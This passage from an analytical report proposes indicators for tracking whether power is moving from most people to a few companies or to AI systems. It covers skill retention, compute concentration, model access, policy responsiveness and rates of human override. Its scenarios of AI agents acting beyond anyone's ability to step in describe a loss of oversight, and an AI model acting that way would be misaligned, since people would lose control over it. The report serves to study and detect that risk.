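The result can also depend on which skill researchers test. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a simulator and reduced the automation. The pilots' hand-flying remained mostly intact, even if they had little recent practice. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. A test of hand-flying alone would have missed this loss.

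How researchers calculate the result matters too. Suppose a benefits clerk handled 20 cases a day before AI and handles 60 with it. If she can still handle 20 when the system is off, her skill is intact:

remaining skill = output without AI now ÷ output before AI = 20 ÷ 20 = 100%

But the office may now have promised to handle 60 cases a day for each clerk, so it would fall badly behind without AI:

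capacity without AI = output without AI now ÷ output with AI = 20 ÷ 60 = 33%

An office can become dependent on AI without anyone losing a skill, if it keeps fewer people who can do the work. Suppose an office had three caseworkers who each handled 20 cases without AI, and only one of them remains. If she could now handle only 12 cases without AI, she would have 60% of her earlier skill, and the office would have 20% of its earlier capacity without AI.

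Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could return to human decision-making if needed. To do so, they would have to keep enough human expertise, knowledge of how the institution works, and ways for people to deliberate together. Testing workers individually could miss a loss of shared knowledge, which Acemoglu and colleagues predict will happen when AI gives people less reason to learn. A programmer may do well in a test because she can still look up fixes that others posted years ago, even if hardly anyone posts new ones.

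*Who's in Charge?* draws its evidence from what people tell Claude. In more than one conversation in 10,000, users showed severe dependence, for instance by writing that they could not get through the day without Claude. Such remarks are worth tracking, but people can exaggerate, and many who depend on AI will never mention it.

### Who controls the computers and the strongest models

The most capable AI systems need large numbers of specialised chips to train and run. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. Private companies' share of the total computing power rose from about 40% to 80%, while the share held by governments and universities shrank. The United States had about 75% of the total and China about 15%. The dataset covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing power, so the trend is more reliable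 than the exact shares.

A figure for all companies together doesn't show whether a few of them dominate. Competition authorities use the sum of squared market shares to measure this, and its inverse gives an effective number of owners:

effective number of owners = 1 ÷ (sum of each owner's share, squared)

If five companies each own 20% of the computing power, the effective number of companies is 5. If one owns 60% and the other four own 10% each, the effective number falls to 2.5.

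Cloud companies rent out much of their computing power, so ownership and control can differ. A university that can rent chips from any of ten companies depends little on any one of them. If the only suppliers also compete with their customers in AI, they have a reason to refuse them or charge them more. How many suppliers would accept a given customer, and how quickly, would therefore be a better sign of power than how many chips each company owns.

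Researchers need a similar record of access to the strongest models. They could track how long developers use each new model before the public gets it, who else has it in the meantime and what it costs. OpenAI and a few partners had GPT-4 for seven months before the public did, but no regular series of such figures exists. A longer delay could also mean that developers were testing more carefully, so a stronger warning would be employers or governments having a model that the people they dealt with could not get.

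### What voters want and what they get

If AI companies are gaining political influence, we would expect policy to move away from what voters want and towards what the companies want. About eight in ten American adults want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, yet the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and sets no penalties. This comparison may overstate the gap between policy and public opinion, because people who agree on a general aim may disagree about every law that would serve it.

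Voters often don't get what they want on other subjects either. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) examined 1,779 proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002. Even when about 80% of the public favoured a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time. Some of this resistance to change is deliberate, because constitutions make change difficult and protect people's rights against majorities.

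Gilens and Page also found that ordinary citizens' views had almost no effect on policy after accounting for what affluent people and organised interests wanted. But affluent and middle-income Americans usually want the same things. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the proposals Gilens and Page studied, and that the rich got their way on 53% of those. Measuring influence therefore requires cases where the two groups want different things.

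A useful measure for AI would take specific proposals on which pollsters had asked the public and companies had taken a position, then count how many became law within, say, four years. If 10 of 25 AI proposals with about 80% support passed, AI policy would be about as responsive to the public as American policy usually is. If only 2 passed, and AI companies had opposed most of the other 23, that would be a strong warning. The measure would still miss proposals that pollsters never asked about because no politician dared to make them.

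### Nine indicators side by side

The first six indicators below mostly concern power moving from most people to a few, and the last three mostly concern power moving from people to AI systems. A leading indicator would probably change before people lost much influence, and a lagging indicator would change afterwards.

| Indicator | Latest reading | Change that would signal erosion | Main confounder | Leads or lags |
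|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 53.0% in US businesses outside farming, third quarter of 2026 | It falls fastest where AI takes over most work | Market power and offshoring | Lags |
| Ownership | Wealthiest tenth of US households holds close to 90% of household-owned shares, poorer half about 1% | The poorer half's share shrinks, or ownership of AI companies narrows | Changes in share prices, and pensions that the figures exclude | Leads, since it determines who gets later income |
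| Revenue from taxing work | Roughly two-thirds of US federal revenue in 2025 (estimate) | It falls while revenue from AI companies rises | Tax reforms, ageing and a good year for profits | Lags wages, but may lead changes in how governments treat people |
| Access to the strongest models | NO REGULAR DATA | Powerful users have them for longer before others do | Safety testing | Leads |
| Control of computing power | Companies had about 80% of the power in a partial dataset from 2025 | Fewer owners control more of it and refuse more customers | Incomplete data and rented chips | Leads |
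| Gap between public opinion and AI policy | NO REGULAR DATA; polls show large majorities for more control | Popular AI proposals fail more often than popular proposals on other subjects, especially if companies oppose them | Ordinary gridlock and the wording of polls | Lags |
| Human override | Claude Code users reject 3% of permission requests and 39% of plans (2026) | People catch fewer planted errors or see fewer important decisions | More accurate AI, and changes in which cases reach people | Leads |
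| Trade between AI agents | NO ECONOMY-WIDE DATA | More deals have no person on either side who could cancel them in time | Ordinary automated trading under human rules | Leads |
| Tested ability to work without AI | NO REGULAR DATA; Polish doctors found growths in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% | People lose skills they need to check or replace AI | Changes in workload, staff or patients | Leads |

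Most of the missing data are for indicators that would give early warning. Governments have measured wages and taxes for decades because they needed the figures to run the economy. Companies hold most of the data on access to models and trade between agents, and they may have little reason to publish them. Anthropic and Cursor chose what to report about their own tools, and both were describing features they wanted customers to use.

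### Reading the indicators together

Power would be moving to a few people if the labour share and revenue from taxing work fell as AI spread, ownership stayed narrow, and fewer companies controlled the strongest models and computers. The evidence would be much stronger if policy then moved towards what those companies wanted and away from what voters wanted. Tests of human oversight could miss this shift, because the companies' executives might still catch every error planted to test them and overrule AI whenever they liked.

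If power were shifting to AI instead, reviewers would miss more planted errors, fewer people could do the work without AI, and AI agents would increasingly trade with one another without anyone able to step in. These changes would have to affect people at the top too. If an office clerk cannot stop the system but the chief executive can, and often does, power has moved to the chief executive.

People could also gain power while the labour share fell. In that case, the poorer half would own a growing share of capital, workers would get strong models as soon as their employers did, and popular policies would pass at least as often as before. Reviewers would catch more errors with AI's help than they used to alone, and would keep enough skill to do the work themselves when the AI failed.

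Current measurements don't clearly fit any of these patterns. The low labour share, narrow ownership and growing corporate control of computing power are what we would expect if power were becoming more concentrated, but the labour share was falling and ownership was narrow long before today's AI. Programmers approve most routine requests without much scrutiny, yet they reject many plans. The Polish study suggests that some doctors may be losing skill, while judges seem to have become less influenced by automated advice.

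Several bad readings are stronger evidence than one, but only if they have separate causes. Suppose each of four indicators has a 30% chance of getting worse for reasons unrelated to AI. If they are independent, all four get worse by chance less than 1% of the time (0.3⁴). If three always move together, the chance rises to 9% (0.3²). The labour share and revenue from taxing work shouldn't count as two separate warnings, because lower wages reduce both.

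No single indicator is enough, because people's influence doesn't depend on any one institution. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that humanity has no central authority whose power we could check. It describes humanity's control as a collective ability to set and reset the goals that determine its future, and attributes its past resilience to having many parts that fail in different ways. Wages, for example, don't measure political control, since citizens who earn little from work may still control their government through elections, while well-paid workers may live under a dictator.

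Averaging all nine indicators into one score would hide such differences. If a government gave every citizen shares in AI companies while its officials lost the ability to overrule their AI systems, the improvement in ownership could offset the fall in human override and leave the score unchanged.
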